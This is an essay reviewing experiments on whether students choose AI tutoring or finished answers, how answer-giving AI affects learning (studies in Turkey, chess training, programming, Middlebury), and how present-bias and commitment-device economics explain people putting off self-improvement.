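In a data-analytics course at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, business students who tried both kinds of AI preferred the one that taught them. *Say Hello to Your New AI Study Buddy* (Kellogg Insight, 2026) describes the experiment, which Robert Bray and Sébastien Martin ran. They instructed an AI model to offer small hints and not to "blurt out the answer". Before each of 19 quizzes, they randomly gave half the students this tutor for the optional homework and the other half ordinary ChatGPT. Over 17,946 homework questions, 47 per cent of students reported a very positive experience with the tutor, compared with 26 per cent for ChatGPT, and 40 per cent found the tutor very helpful, compared with 30 per cent for ChatGPT. The preference for the tutor grew as the assignments became harder.

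This is better evidence that students like tutoring than a survey about a hypothetical tutor, because these students had used both tools. But the researchers decided who got which tool, so no student had to choose the tutor when short of time. The researchers also gave the tutor an explanation of each assignment, which plain ChatGPT lacked, and students may have valued that more than the hints. Students with the tutor didn't spend longer on the homework or attempt more of it.

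People may rate one chatbot higher but use another more. *The Answer Machine*, a blog post, reviews an experiment in which 583 analytics students reportedly rated a guiding chatbot above plain ChatGPT but used plain ChatGPT 12.9 per cent more. The result deserves little weight, because the review gets the researchers' names wrong and doesn't make clear whether students could choose between the chatbots or merely sent more messages to the one they had.

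Other students seem to use AI sensibly without anyone making them. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), 334 university students prepared for an exam that rewarded good results, some of them with an AI tutor. Having the tutor did not lead students to cut back on reading. In *Characterizing Students' LLM Usage Behaviors and Their Association with Learning* (2026), a study of a course built around critical-thinking tasks, most students appeared to adjust their use of AI over time to suit their learning, without explicit guidance. But the course was small, and the review *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) cites a study where the opposite happened, with students engaging critically with an AI at first but coming to rely on direct answers in later sessions.

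### Switching on a study mode

Students can now choose whether to use ChatGPT's "Study mode" or Gemini's "Guided Learning", which are meant to take them through a problem. Pearson's *What is Gemini's 'Guided Learning' and ChatGPT's 'Study mode'?* (2026) suggests that teachers run a homework question with and without the mode and ask the class which version feels quicker but less useful later.

These modes come close to the choice Ana faces, because the same AI will teach or answer and she can change her mind halfway through. The best evidence would be how many students keep the mode on when they get stuck. The number who had ever switched one on would be weak evidence, as was the number who had tried Khanmigo once. Some computing instructors in *Relying on LLMs* (2026) expected students to leave for models that give answers. To prevent this "deserting", they proposed making restrictions the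 default and adding game-like or sympathetic touches.

Even large tallies of what students do with AI can be too broad to show whether they choose teaching or answers. Tulane University's *How Students Actually Use AI, When No One Is Watching* reports that about 39 per cent of conversations create or improve educational content, and about 34 per cent involve technical explanation and problem solving. Ana's requests for finished homework and for a lesson in statistics could both fall into the second category. A tally would show which she chose only if it separated explanations she uses in her own attempt from solutions that replace it.

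Some students choose to have AI teach them rather than do the work for them. OpenAI's *The AI cheating panic is loud* quotes a first-year student who uses ChatGPT to explain concepts that the lectures in his introductory computing course left unclear. He won't let it write code for the course, because he thinks beginners need to understand the fundamentals. OpenAI sells ChatGPT and chose this example, so it doesn't show how common such students are.

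### Homework is rarely a free choice

Nearly all this evidence comes from people studying something their school or university required. A biochemistry student may need the course for her degree and have no wish to remember any of it. If she takes the answer, she isn't giving up a learning goal of her own. Choosing answers in a compulsory course is therefore weaker evidence against premise 4 than choosing them in a course taken out of interest.

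Grades add to the problem because they usually reward the work a student hands in, however she produced it. If a correct solution earns full marks and an honest attempt earns half, she loses marks as well as time by attempting the work herself, so she may take the answer even if she wants to learn. People in Yudkowsky's imagined future would not face that penalty.

Deadlines change what a student asks for. Kobler and colleagues found that almost 60 per cent of a semester's use of one study tool fell in a single exam week, and that students' messages to the optional tools became 36 to 96 per cent shorter around assessments. A student who asked in week three how an enzyme works may want only the answer in week twelve. She may have left the work so late because of present bias, or because she had three exams in the same week.

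The computer science students with the unrestricted assistant spread their use much more evenly over the semester, and they still sought answers in 92 per cent of their conversations. So a crisis before the exam can't be the whole explanation. However, these students had weekly assignments and an assistant that wasn't set up to teach, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences.

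Schools also push students towards tutoring. The business students at Kellogg had a quiz after each homework, and Fischer and colleagues rewarded good exam results. *Characterizing Students' LLM Usage Behaviors* suggests that students may need more guidance in courses where they can't easily see how their use of AI affects their exams. Someone who will never sit an exam has one less reason to copy answers or to ask for a lesson.

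It is therefore uncertain whether people would choose lessons more or less often if grades and deadlines disappeared. One small clue is that slightly more of the physics students named convenience than deadlines as a reason for turning to AI, and a finished answer would still be more convenient than a lesson even without deadlines.

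## What happens to learning when an AI simply gives people what they ask for?

Researchers have tested whether people learn as much from reading a finished solution as from working one out. They let people practise with an AI, then took it away and gave them a test. People who had the AI do the work usually remembered little of it, and in one large school experiment, pupils who practised with a chatbot did worse on the test than classmates who had only their books. People who used AI for explanations often did better than those without it.

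### Taking the AI away

Suppose Ana and her classmate Ben can each solve four out of ten statistics problems. Ana does her homework with an AI that gives her the answers, and hands in nine correct solutions. Ben works alone and gets five right. A week later they both take a test without help, and Ana solves five problems while Ben solves seven. Ana did much better on the homework, but she improved by only one problem and Ben improved by three.

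Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, distinguishes the work a person produces with help from the change in what the person can do without it. Psychologists call these performance and learning, and either can rise without the other. AI companies can see performance in millions of chat logs, but they can't tell from those logs how Ana did in the test.

AI help can improve a student's work while reducing what they learn, because much of the learning comes from the tiresome parts of practice. A student who solves a problem alone has to recall a method, notice when it isn't working and find the mistake. Psychologists call this kind of challenge a "desirable difficulty", because practice that feels harder often leads to more durable learning. An AI that takes over these steps makes the practice less useful, but one that explains an idea the student is stuck on can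 help them get more out of it. The overall effect therefore depends on which parts of the work the AI replaces.

People can even forget work they have just handed in. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 people who programmed with an AI and 26 who programmed without one. On one task, the AI users took 5.9 minutes on average and the others took 11.4. Right after the session, 85 per cent of those who had worked alone could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48 per cent of the AI users. Two days later, 41 per cent of the AI users could not recall any line, compared with 4 per cent of the others. Recalling a line of code is a minor skill, but the AI users also scored lower on the full quiz both times.

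### A chatbot, a tutor or a textbook

The best-known experiment took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. For *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) followed nearly a thousand pupils in about fifty maths classes. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

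The classes differed only in the help they had during practice. Some had their course books and notes. Others also had a plain chatbot built on GPT-4, which usually gave the solution when asked. A third group had a tutor built on the same model but instructed to give hints and never the full solution. Teachers also gave this tutor the correct answers and a list of common mistakes.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
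|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Hint-giving tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The scores in the two AI rows combine the average for the book-only classes with the researchers' estimate of each tool's effect. Compared with books alone, the plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent but lowered exam scores by 17 per cent, or 5.4 points. The tutor more than doubled practice scores but left exam scores about the same.

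Pupils most often just asked the chatbot for the answer. When Bastani and colleagues did the same ten times for each practice problem, it was right only 51 per cent of the time. But the evidence suggests that copying, rather than the chatbot's mistakes, explains the poor exam results. On problems where the chatbot tended to reason wrongly, pupils' practice scores fell, but they did no worse than usual on the matching exam problem. Arithmetic slips hurt their practice scores about as much as reasoning errors did, although teenagers who were reading the solutions should have caught many of the slips. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, so pupils who copied from them would get better practice marks but probably wouldn't do any better in the exam.

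Practice counted towards pupils' grades, which gave them a reason to copy. The exam came straight after the practice, so the experiment can't show how much pupils remembered a month later. The tutor had both the correct solutions and instructions to withhold them, so the results don't show how much of its advantage came from withholding answers.

Even so, this is a worse result for AI that simply fulfils requests than the low use of AI tutors in Tennessee. Pupils who ignore a tutor are no worse off for having it, but the Turkish pupils got what they asked for and learned less than they would have without the AI.

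Other AI tutors have improved learning. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) describes a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. When a pupil got a maths question wrong, the platform offered either a written hint or an online chat with a tutor. In some chats, Google's LearnLM model drafted the messages and a human tutor checked them before sending. On the first question of the next topic, 66.2 per cent of pupils helped by the AI answered correctly, compared with 60.7 per cent of those helped by a human alone and 56.2 per cent of those given a written hint. The AI's lead over hints was almost certainly not due to chance, though its lead over human tutors could be.

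The human tutors sent about three-quarters of the AI's drafts unchanged. They most often stepped in to adjust the pace, because the AI kept asking questions after pupils had run out of patience. One tutor described children who had found the answer and wanted to leave.

### Chess players who wanted to improve

Chess club members have chosen to learn chess, whereas a pupil who copies maths homework may never have wanted to learn maths. The club members' requests are therefore better evidence of what happens when people who want to improve can also get the answer. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani gave 216 chess club members a 12-week online training programme to follow at home. All had trained for at least a year, and about half were 18 or younger, according to *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* (Glessmer, 2026).

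In INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, Poulidis describes an experiment in which all participants played training games with an AI that gave tips at important moments. A randomly chosen group could also press a button for more help whenever they liked, including the best next move. The players without the button improved by 64 per cent, and those with it by 30 per cent.

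The players with the button asked for help about five times a game in the first week and 11 times a game by the twelfth. They won more in training at first, but the other group caught up. They also played 24 per cent fewer training games, and many said that pressing the button made the games less rewarding. Part of the gap may therefore come from practising less, and not only from thinking less during each game. The gap remained when the researchers tested the players again weeks later.

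Having the button did less harm to players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the trial, but it harmed stronger players no less than beginners. The harm came from help with positions that were difficult but within the player's ability. Help with trivial positions, or with ones that were far too hard for the player, made little difference.

The players with the button did improve, and because both groups had an AI, the trial can't show whether they would have improved more by practising without one. But the trial comes closest to testing a request-fulfilling AI on people who want to improve, as the AI's makers hope they will, and these players improved less than half as much when they could ask for whatever they wanted.

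### Told to hurry, or told to learn

Professional programmers show a similar pattern. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks using Trio, a library of Python code that none of them had used before. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Then everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

InfoQ (2026) reported that programmers with the AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, while those without it averaged 67 per cent. Those with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers who worked alone had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them.

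Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
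| Asked for code with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The groups are tiny, and the 86 per cent comes from two people. But the programmers who asked only about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything to the AI, scored 26 points higher, and did about as well as people who had no AI.

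The researchers paid everyone a flat fee and told them to finish as fast as they could, so the programmers had little reason beyond curiosity to learn Trio. In an early pilot, 35 per cent of those who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

People got more from the same kind of tool when they had more reason to learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They told the students that their main task was to learn, and rewarded correct answers with tickets for a cash lottery. Half of the students, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT or any other AI, and about 70 per cent of that half did.

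The students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 points higher on a test immediately afterwards, without AI, than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent. They were also more likely to break the rules during that test, which may account for about a fifth of their lead. A week later, when nobody broke the rules, they were still 3.9 points ahead, though the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Both groups had studied for about the same time, but those with AI spent less of it writing and more reading and searching.

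Contractor and Reyes then used the chat logs to separate students who had the AI explain things from those who had it do the work. The table shows, in standard deviations, how far each group was above or below the students without AI. A student in the middle of the class who gains 0.3 standard deviations overtakes about 12 per cent of her classmates.

| How students used AI | Share of users | Essay with AI | Essay a week later | Test the same day | Test a week later |
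|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For explanations | 61% | +0.09 | +0.23 | +0.34 | +0.24 |
| For both | 27% | +0.89 | +0.25 | +0.58 | +0.28 |
| To do the work | 9% | +1.50 | −0.14 | +0.29 | −0.24 |

The students who had the AI write for them handed in by far the best essays, but a week later they showed no benefit from it. There were probably only six or seven of them, so the negative figures may be due to chance, although the fall in their essay scores was statistically significant.

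Students can benefit from constant access to an AI when they have no task it could do for them. In the experiment by Fischer and colleagues, students at a laboratory in Berlin had 25 minutes to study a few pages of an economics textbook before a test. Some had an AI tutor throughout, others got it after ten minutes of reading alone, and the rest had only the text. Students with constant access scored 8.6 per cent higher than those with only the text. Those who had to wait scored 3.4 per cent higher, which could be due to chance, although the researchers had expected the enforced reading to help. The students who had to wait sent a burst of long questions as soon as the tutor appeared, while those with constant access gradually worked it into their reading.

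The students had no essay or problem set to hand over to the AI, so they could use it for little besides understanding the text. It was mainly the students who knew less at the start, and those who said they seldom procrastinated, who gained. Ana would fit the first group better than the second.

Overall, experiments on AI and learning lean towards a benefit. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other studies and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, but many of them tested AI that its makers had adapted for teaching. Fan describes two experiments in which access to AI did harm. In trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 people, those who had used AI did worse once they had to work without it, mainly if they had asked for solutions instead of hints. Barcaui gave 120 people a surprise test 45 days after they had studied, and those who had unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 points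 lower than those who studied by traditional means.

### Do explanations help, or do better learners ask for them?

The programmers and the Middlebury students chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been more motivated or more able to begin with, and might have learned more regardless of what the AI did.

Comparing the exam scores of students who ask AI for explanations with those of students who ask for answers can mislead. In a hypothetical class of 100, fifty keen students will score 70 on the exam and the other fifty will score 50, however they use AI. Forty of the keen students and ten of the others ask for explanations, and everyone else asks for answers. The students who asked for explanations then average 66, and those who asked for answers average 54. The 12-point gap exists only because more of the keen students chose explanations, which had no effect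 on anyone's score.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles. People who had asked an AI for help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, while those who had never asked solved 3.86. People who find puzzles hard are more likely to ask, so the raw difference doesn't show that asking slowed them down. The researchers used a statistical model to separate people's initial ability from how much it changed.

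Fan sorts studies by how well they deal with this problem. The most convincing ones randomly assign the kind of help people get, as the experiment in Turkey did. The chess trial also meets that standard. Other experiments randomly assign access to AI but let people use it as they like. Shen and Tamkin's 17-point gap between programmers with and without AI is therefore good evidence about the effect of access. But because the programmers with AI chose how to use it, comparing those who delegated with those who asked about concepts is not good evidence about the effect of delegation. The Middlebury table has the same limitation.

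Observational studies are the weakest evidence of cause, but they can follow far more people for longer. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) tracked 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Fan notes that users who showed signs of relying on AI tended to gain less skill if they practised less as a result, but not if they used AI to support their practice. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a working paper by Rismanchian and colleagues (discussed by FutureEd), examined 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent less time on the kinds of problem it could do for them. Their scores rose on unsupervised tests and fell on supervised ones. Copying would produce this pattern, though other things also changed in those years.

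People may also ask for help at the wrong moments. Riedl and Bogert's *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity* examined 52,000 players on an online chess platform. The players were much more likely to ask an AI to review their play after a success than after a failure. Reviewing failures was associated with better play later, and reviewing successes with worse play.

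Experiments that steer randomly chosen people towards one way of using the same AI give better evidence that explanations themselves help. Contractor and Reyes found six. In four, including the one in Turkey, people steered towards doing more of the thinking scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests. The methods included written advice, a fixed sequence of prompts and a requirement to take notes. In the fifth, people learned no more from a specially designed tutor than from ChatGPT. In the sixth, written advice stopped students pasting in whole questions but did not improve their exam results.

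*HelpCoach* (Jin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested a lighter push on 40 college students learning web programming. All had a short training in how to ask an AI for help and then used the same chatbot. For half of them, an add-on detected vague questions and prompted the student to say which idea was causing trouble and what sort of help they wanted, such as a hint or an example. Asking better questions helped those students remember considerably more a week later, though the size of the gain is uncertain with only 20 people in each group.

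Fan cautions that researchers can assign a tool but can't control whether people think while using it, a limit that applies even to the best of these experiments. A pupil can collect hints without reading them, and someone who gets a complete solution can check every line. So it remains likely, but unproven, that the learner's own thinking makes the difference.

### Can learners tell?

People can misjudge how much each kind of help teaches them, which makes it hard to choose between them in an informed way. In a study of physics classes at Harvard, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) found that students learned more when they worked on problems in class than when they listened to a lecture, but felt that they had learned less. Students can mistake the ease of following a polished lecture for understanding, while those who struggle with a problem notice what they don't know.

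Surveys of ordinary courses also suggest that students feel they learn less in more active classes. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5 per cent of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77 per cent in classes with little. But in a randomised trial with medical students, *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, students felt they learned more in the active sessions. The researchers suggest that people who already have a degree may be better judges of their own learning. Liking a lesson and learning from it can also go together. KQED reported on a Harvard experiment in which physics students learned more than twice as much with an AI tutor as in class, in less time, and felt more engaged.

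The Turkish pupils misjudged how both AI tools affected them. Those with the plain chatbot did worse in the exam than classmates with only books, but did not think they had done worse or learned less. Those with the hint-giving tutor thought they had done significantly better, but had done about the same. A pupil who relied on these impressions would have no reason to give up the chatbot.

Adults judged AI's effect on their learning better in two of the other experiments. The programmers who used AI reported learning less than those who worked alone, and they had learned less. At Middlebury, the students who had been allowed AI thought it had raised their scores on the second test by 3.0 points on average, close to the actual 3.9. Those who had not been allowed AI guessed that it would have raised theirs by 25.5 points. More than 80 per cent of students at the college already used AI, so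 they had evidently not learned from everyday use how much it helped. They may learn this better by studying with AI and then taking a test without it.

CEV's "knew more" clause could correct mistakes like these, but the chess players already knew that the button was bad for their learning. "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on," one told the researchers, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Yet the players pressed the button more often as the weeks went by.

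### When taking the answer costs nothing

A florist who asks an AI to chart her sales figures for the bank may not want to learn how to make charts. In that case, failing a spreadsheet test without the AI afterwards would not matter to her. She may even learn more that evening if she spends the time she saved on growing orchids. None of these experiments measured what people did with the time an AI saved them.

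An expert who hands over routine work also loses little, at least in the short run, because she already has the skill. The chess players' experience with trivial positions fits this. A learner also loses little by getting help with something far too difficult, since he would have got nowhere alone.

Bastani and colleagues compare chatbots with typing and calculators, which made handwriting and mental arithmetic less necessary. But they argue that a chatbot can replace a much wider range of intellectual skills, and that it is often wrong, so its users need enough knowledge to check its answers. AI has since become more accurate, but programmers who are responsible for code that an AI wrote still need to be able to check that code. Finding errors was the skill that suffered most in Shen and Tamkin's experiment.

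It is harder to say whether the Turkish pupils lost anything they valued. Some probably had no interest in maths. But the exam counted towards their grades, and a pupil who cared only about grades would have been glad of the extra practice marks but sorry about the lower exam marks.

In Yudkowsky's imagined future nobody takes the AI away, so a defender of the 2001 picture could object to testing what people can do without it. That is a good objection for anyone who wants only the results. But Ana said that she wanted to learn statistics, and an AI that always has the right answer leaves her as ignorant of the subject as before. She would not have to give up the AI to learn, because she could ask it for explanations, as most of the AI users at Middlebury did.

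## Why do people put off improvements they say they want?

Some chess players kept pressing a button even though they knew it was bad for their learning, and some physics students got solutions from AI more often than they thought best. Economists explain such behaviour with a simple model in which a person sincerely plans to do something worthwhile but no longer wants to when the time comes.

### Giving extra weight to tonight

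Standard economic theory assumes that people discount the future at a steady rate. If Ana values next week's pleasures at 99 per cent of today's, she also values each later week's pleasures at 99 per cent of those a week earlier.

The quasi-hyperbolic model adds one number to this theory. The value a person now places on a course of action is

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

where u₀ is the pleasure or pain she feels now, u₁ what she will feel one period later, and so on. Delta (δ) is the steady discount factor. Beta (β) shrinks everything that is not happening now by the same proportion. With β equal to 1 the model is the standard theory, and with β below 1 it describes present bias. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, credit the formula to Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak, who proposed it in 1968. David Laibson took it up in the 1990s.

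Suppose an evening of studying statistics requires 6 units of effort from Ana immediately and brings her 10 units of benefit later, and that her β is 0.5 and her δ is 1.

| Her choice | Effort | Benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonight, about studying tonight | −6 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | −1 |
| Tonight, about studying next week | 0.5 × −6 = −3 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | +2 |
| Next week, about studying that evening | −6 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | −1 |

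A person turns down tonight's session and plans one for next week. When next week comes, the effort is immediate again, and she turns that session down too.

Ordinary impatience would not produce this reversal. Suppose Ana had no present bias but halved the value of everything for each week she had to wait, and the benefit came a week after the studying. Tonight's session would again be worth −1, and next week's would be worth −3 + 2.5, or −0.5. She would refuse both, so she would have no plan to break.

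### Knowing oneself

O'Donoghue and Rabin distinguish "naifs", who do not foresee their own present bias, from "sophisticates", who do. If Ana is naive, she believes each week that she will study the following week. Over a 12-week term she plans to study 12 times and never does. From the long-run point of view that O'Donoghue and Rabin use to measure her loss, each session was worth 10 − 6 = 4, so she has lost 48 units without ever deciding to give up statistics. Whether her long-run preferences should take priority over her preferences in the moment is open to dispute.

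A sophisticated Ana knows that she will refuse again next week. Knowing this doesn't make her study, but it gives her a reason to want a commitment device, such as an immediate fine for skipping. A fine of more than 1 unit would be enough to make her study.

When a job has a deadline, awareness of one's own present bias can be enough to limit delay. O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine someone who must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The films get better each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13. A person without present bias writes the report on the first Saturday. With a β of 0.5, missing a film worth 3 today feels worse than missing one worth 5 next week, which counts as only 2.5. So the naif waits, waits again on the next two Saturdays for the same reason, and misses the best film. The sophisticate also skips the first Saturday but writes the report on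 the second, because she can see that otherwise she will delay until the last.

Awareness can also make things worse when the temptation is a treat. If the same person has a coupon for only one of the four films, the naif expects to wait for the best one but gives in on the third Saturday. The sophisticate knows she will give in eventually, so she uses the coupon on the first film, which is the worst. A student who is sure she will end up asking an AI for the answer may see no point in struggling first.

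The model also helps to explain why so many people start courses they do not finish. *Procrastination on Long-Term Projects* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2002) shows that a naive person may put effort into starting a project and then never complete it, especially if the later stages are harder. Suppose registering for a course takes Ana 1 unit of effort, the coursework takes 6 units the following week, and the benefit, which comes after that, is worth 10. Registering is worth −1 + 0.5 × (10 − 6) = +1 to her, so she signs up. A week later, doing the coursework is worth −6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1, so she stops and gets no benefit from having registered.

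### Paying for a gym and not going

Gym records let economists compare plans with behaviour over years. DellaVigna and Malmendier followed 7,752 members of three New England health clubs in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006). Members who paid a flat fee of more than $70 a month went 4.3 times a month on average, which came to over $17 a visit. The clubs also sold ten visits for $100. Over their whole membership, these members paid about $1,400 on average and could have saved about $600 by paying per visit.

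Their choice makes sense if they expected to go more often. Users predicted 9.5 visits a month, which would have brought even the standard $85 fee down to about $9 a visit. Actual attendance was 4.17 visits a month. People were also slow to stop paying. On average, 2.3 full months passed between a member's last visit and the end of the membership.

DellaVigna and Malmendier tested these findings against several other explanations. People who know their self-control is weak might choose a flat-rate membership because it makes each further visit free and so harder to skip. That would explain the high price per visit but not the members' wrong predictions. A pushy salesman could explain the purchase and perhaps the late cancellation, but not the predictions. Only two of the explanations they considered fit all the main findings. Members may have overestimated their self-control, or they may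 have overestimated how efficient they would be, expecting work to take less time and the gym to be easier to fit in. The records can't be used to tell which of these two is correct.

Quartz's *The surefire way to motivate yourself to go to the gym* describes a trial with 836 new gym members who expected to go three times a week. But they went twice in the first week, and about once a week after eight weeks. Offering some of them up to $60 in gift cards for nine visits in six weeks made no significant difference.

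### Putting off two minutes of work

A laboratory experiment can more easily rule out the possibility that people delay because they hope for a quieter week. For *Working Over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) hired students at the University of California, Berkeley for a seven-week experiment. The tasks were deliberately dull, such as copying blurry Greek letters and completing rows of Tetris. In week 1, the students divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3. In week 2, with the work in front of them, they divided the tasks again without seeing their earlier answers. One of these decisions then determined the work they had to do. Everyone who finished received $100 in week 7, so the decisions affected only when and how much they worked.

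The 80 students in the main analysis assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to week 2 when they decided a week ahead, and 24.1 when they decided on the day. Augenblick and colleagues estimated a β of 0.89. A task took a little under a minute, so the students put off, on average, about two minutes of work out of 24. About 56 per cent of them were present-biased, but 29 per cent took on more work when the day came.

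The same students also divided sums of money between earlier and later dates, and these choices were almost perfectly consistent, with a β of 0.97. A student's β for work did not predict her β for money.

Experiments with money and effort give different results because people can save money and may be able to borrow it, but they can't do either with an hour of copying Greek letters. Someone's choice between $20 now and $22 next month may therefore reflect the interest rate she can get at a bank more than temptation. Older studies that found strong present bias for money also had a problem with trust, since participants who doubted that the researcher would pay next month had good reason to take the cash now.

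Many of the money studies paid "today's" sum some hours after the choice. *How Soon is Now?*, an experiment with 494 people in Kenya, raises the possibility that this delay hid a real present bias. The delay cannot be the whole explanation, because Augenblick and colleagues paid the cash immediately.

*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) found the same gap between money and other rewards when it pooled 220 estimates of present bias from 28 articles on experiments in which people divided rewards or work between dates. On average people were present-biased, but the estimates varied widely, and the kind of reward explained more of the variation than anything else. Researchers had been somewhat more likely to report results that showed present bias, and correcting for this narrowed the gap.

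Cheung, Tymula and Wang pooled 86 studies in the newer *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*. They estimated β at 0.94 for money and 0.75 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.64 to 0.86) for everything else. Present bias was stronger for effort than for money, and strongest for things people consume. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) studied 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest, and their field estimate of β was lower still, at 0.55.

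These differences greatly change how large the later benefit must be before Ana will accept 6 units of effort tonight, as the table shows.

| Kind of choice | β | Benefit she needs |
|---|---|---|
| No present bias | 1.00 | 6.0 |
| Money (Cheung and colleagues) | 0.94 | 6.4 |
| Dull tasks (Augenblick and colleagues) | 0.89 | 6.7 |
| Rewards other than money (Cheung and colleagues) | 0.75 | 8.0 |
| Gym visits (Carrera and colleagues) | 0.55 | 10.9 |

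Her study session has a benefit of 10, so she would refuse it only if her β were as low as the gym members'. When the choice is between studying tonight and never studying, present bias of the size most experiments find makes people reject only improvements that were barely worth the effort.

Most self-improvement can wait, however, and then even a small bias is enough to make people put it off. If naive Ana has a β of 0.89 and can do a study session in any week, studying tonight is worth −6 + 8.9 = 2.9 to her, and studying next week is worth 0.89 × 4 = 3.6. She would rather study tonight than never, but she would most like to do it next week, and when next week comes she will want to wait again. She will keep putting it off unless each week's delay reduces the eventual benefit by more than about 0.7 units. Delay carries such a penalty in a university course with weekly deadlines, but almost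 none in a free online course that is always open.

The experiments may also understate people's present bias at home. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, and found far greater present bias when workers knew their choice was certain to take effect. In most such studies, including the one at Berkeley, each choice has only some chance of taking effect, whereas Ana is certain to get the answer immediately when she asks an AI for it.

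### Do people want help against themselves?

A naif expects to do what she plans, so she sees no need for a commitment device. People who ask for one presumably know they have a problem and want to solve it. Asking for one, like trying to quit smoking, would be better evidence of a real wish than a survey answer.

Some people accept constraints meant to help them follow through on their plans. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) offered people in the Philippines a savings product that restricted access to their own money. Augenblick and colleagues report that women whose answers to hypothetical questions about money showed present bias were more likely to take it. *Self-Control at Work* (2015) describes workers who could choose a contract that paid less than their standard one if they missed a target and no more if they met it. Those who worked unusually hard just before payday, a sign of present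 bias, were more likely to choose this contract and raised their output more under it. The link grew stronger with experience, which would be expected if workers were learning about themselves.

Demand for commitment can fall sharply when it costs even a little, though. In week 4, Augenblick and colleagues let their students raise the chance that the plan they had made in advance would count, rather than the one they made on the day. When this was free, 59 per cent wanted it, but when it cost 25 cents, 91 per cent preferred to keep their options open. The students who chose commitment had been more present-biased in the earlier weeks (a β of 0.84, against 0.97 for the others), so they were not choosing at random. It is also quite reasonable to refuse to pay 25 cents to avoid putting off two minutes of work.

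Laibson set out a more general reason for weak demand in 2015, which Carrera and colleagues develop. Life is unpredictable, and a commitment penalizes people even when they have a good reason to break it. Suppose that on seven evenings out of ten, Ana finds studying easy and does it anyway. On one evening it takes 6 units of effort and she would shirk, and on the other two her sister is ill and she ought not to study. A contract that fines her 3 units for each missed session gains her 4 on the evening when she needed a push, but she loses 6 in fines on the two evenings when her sister is ill. She should refuse it, however well she knows her own weakness. In one simple case that Carrera and colleagues work out, anyone who thinks her own β is 0.8 or higher should turn down every such contract if there is at least a one in five chance that going to the gym won't be worth the effort.

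It is therefore odd that so many people accept these contracts. Carrera and colleagues asked gym members to choose between a guaranteed $80 and $80 only if they came at least a set number of times in four weeks. The second option could never pay more, yet 64 per cent chose it when the target was 8 visits, 49 per cent when it was 12 and 32 per cent when it was 16. The 12-visit contract increased attendance by about 3.5 visits per member.

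Then the researchers offered the reverse, $80 only if the member came *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27 and 34 per cent took that too. Carrera and colleagues (2022) report that about half of those who took a contract to exercise more also took one to exercise less. Few people can have wanted help with both, so many must have misjudged a complicated offer or felt they ought to say yes to the person making it. The researchers reviewed 33 studies of commitment contracts, and only 17 mentioned that either problem might affect the results.

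Telling members how much people at their gym overestimated their attendance made them more aware of their self-control problems but less likely to take the contracts. Members who took the contracts lost the equivalent of $8 to $19 on average, mainly because many missed the target and forfeited the $80.

The members still wanted to go more often, and would pay a little to be pushed. When Carrera and colleagues offered a payment for every visit, members valued the offer at more than the money they expected to earn from it, by $1.78 to $3.00 for each extra visit it would get them to make. But they were poor judges of which push would help, in part because they underestimated their present bias, thinking their β was 0.84 when it was 0.55.

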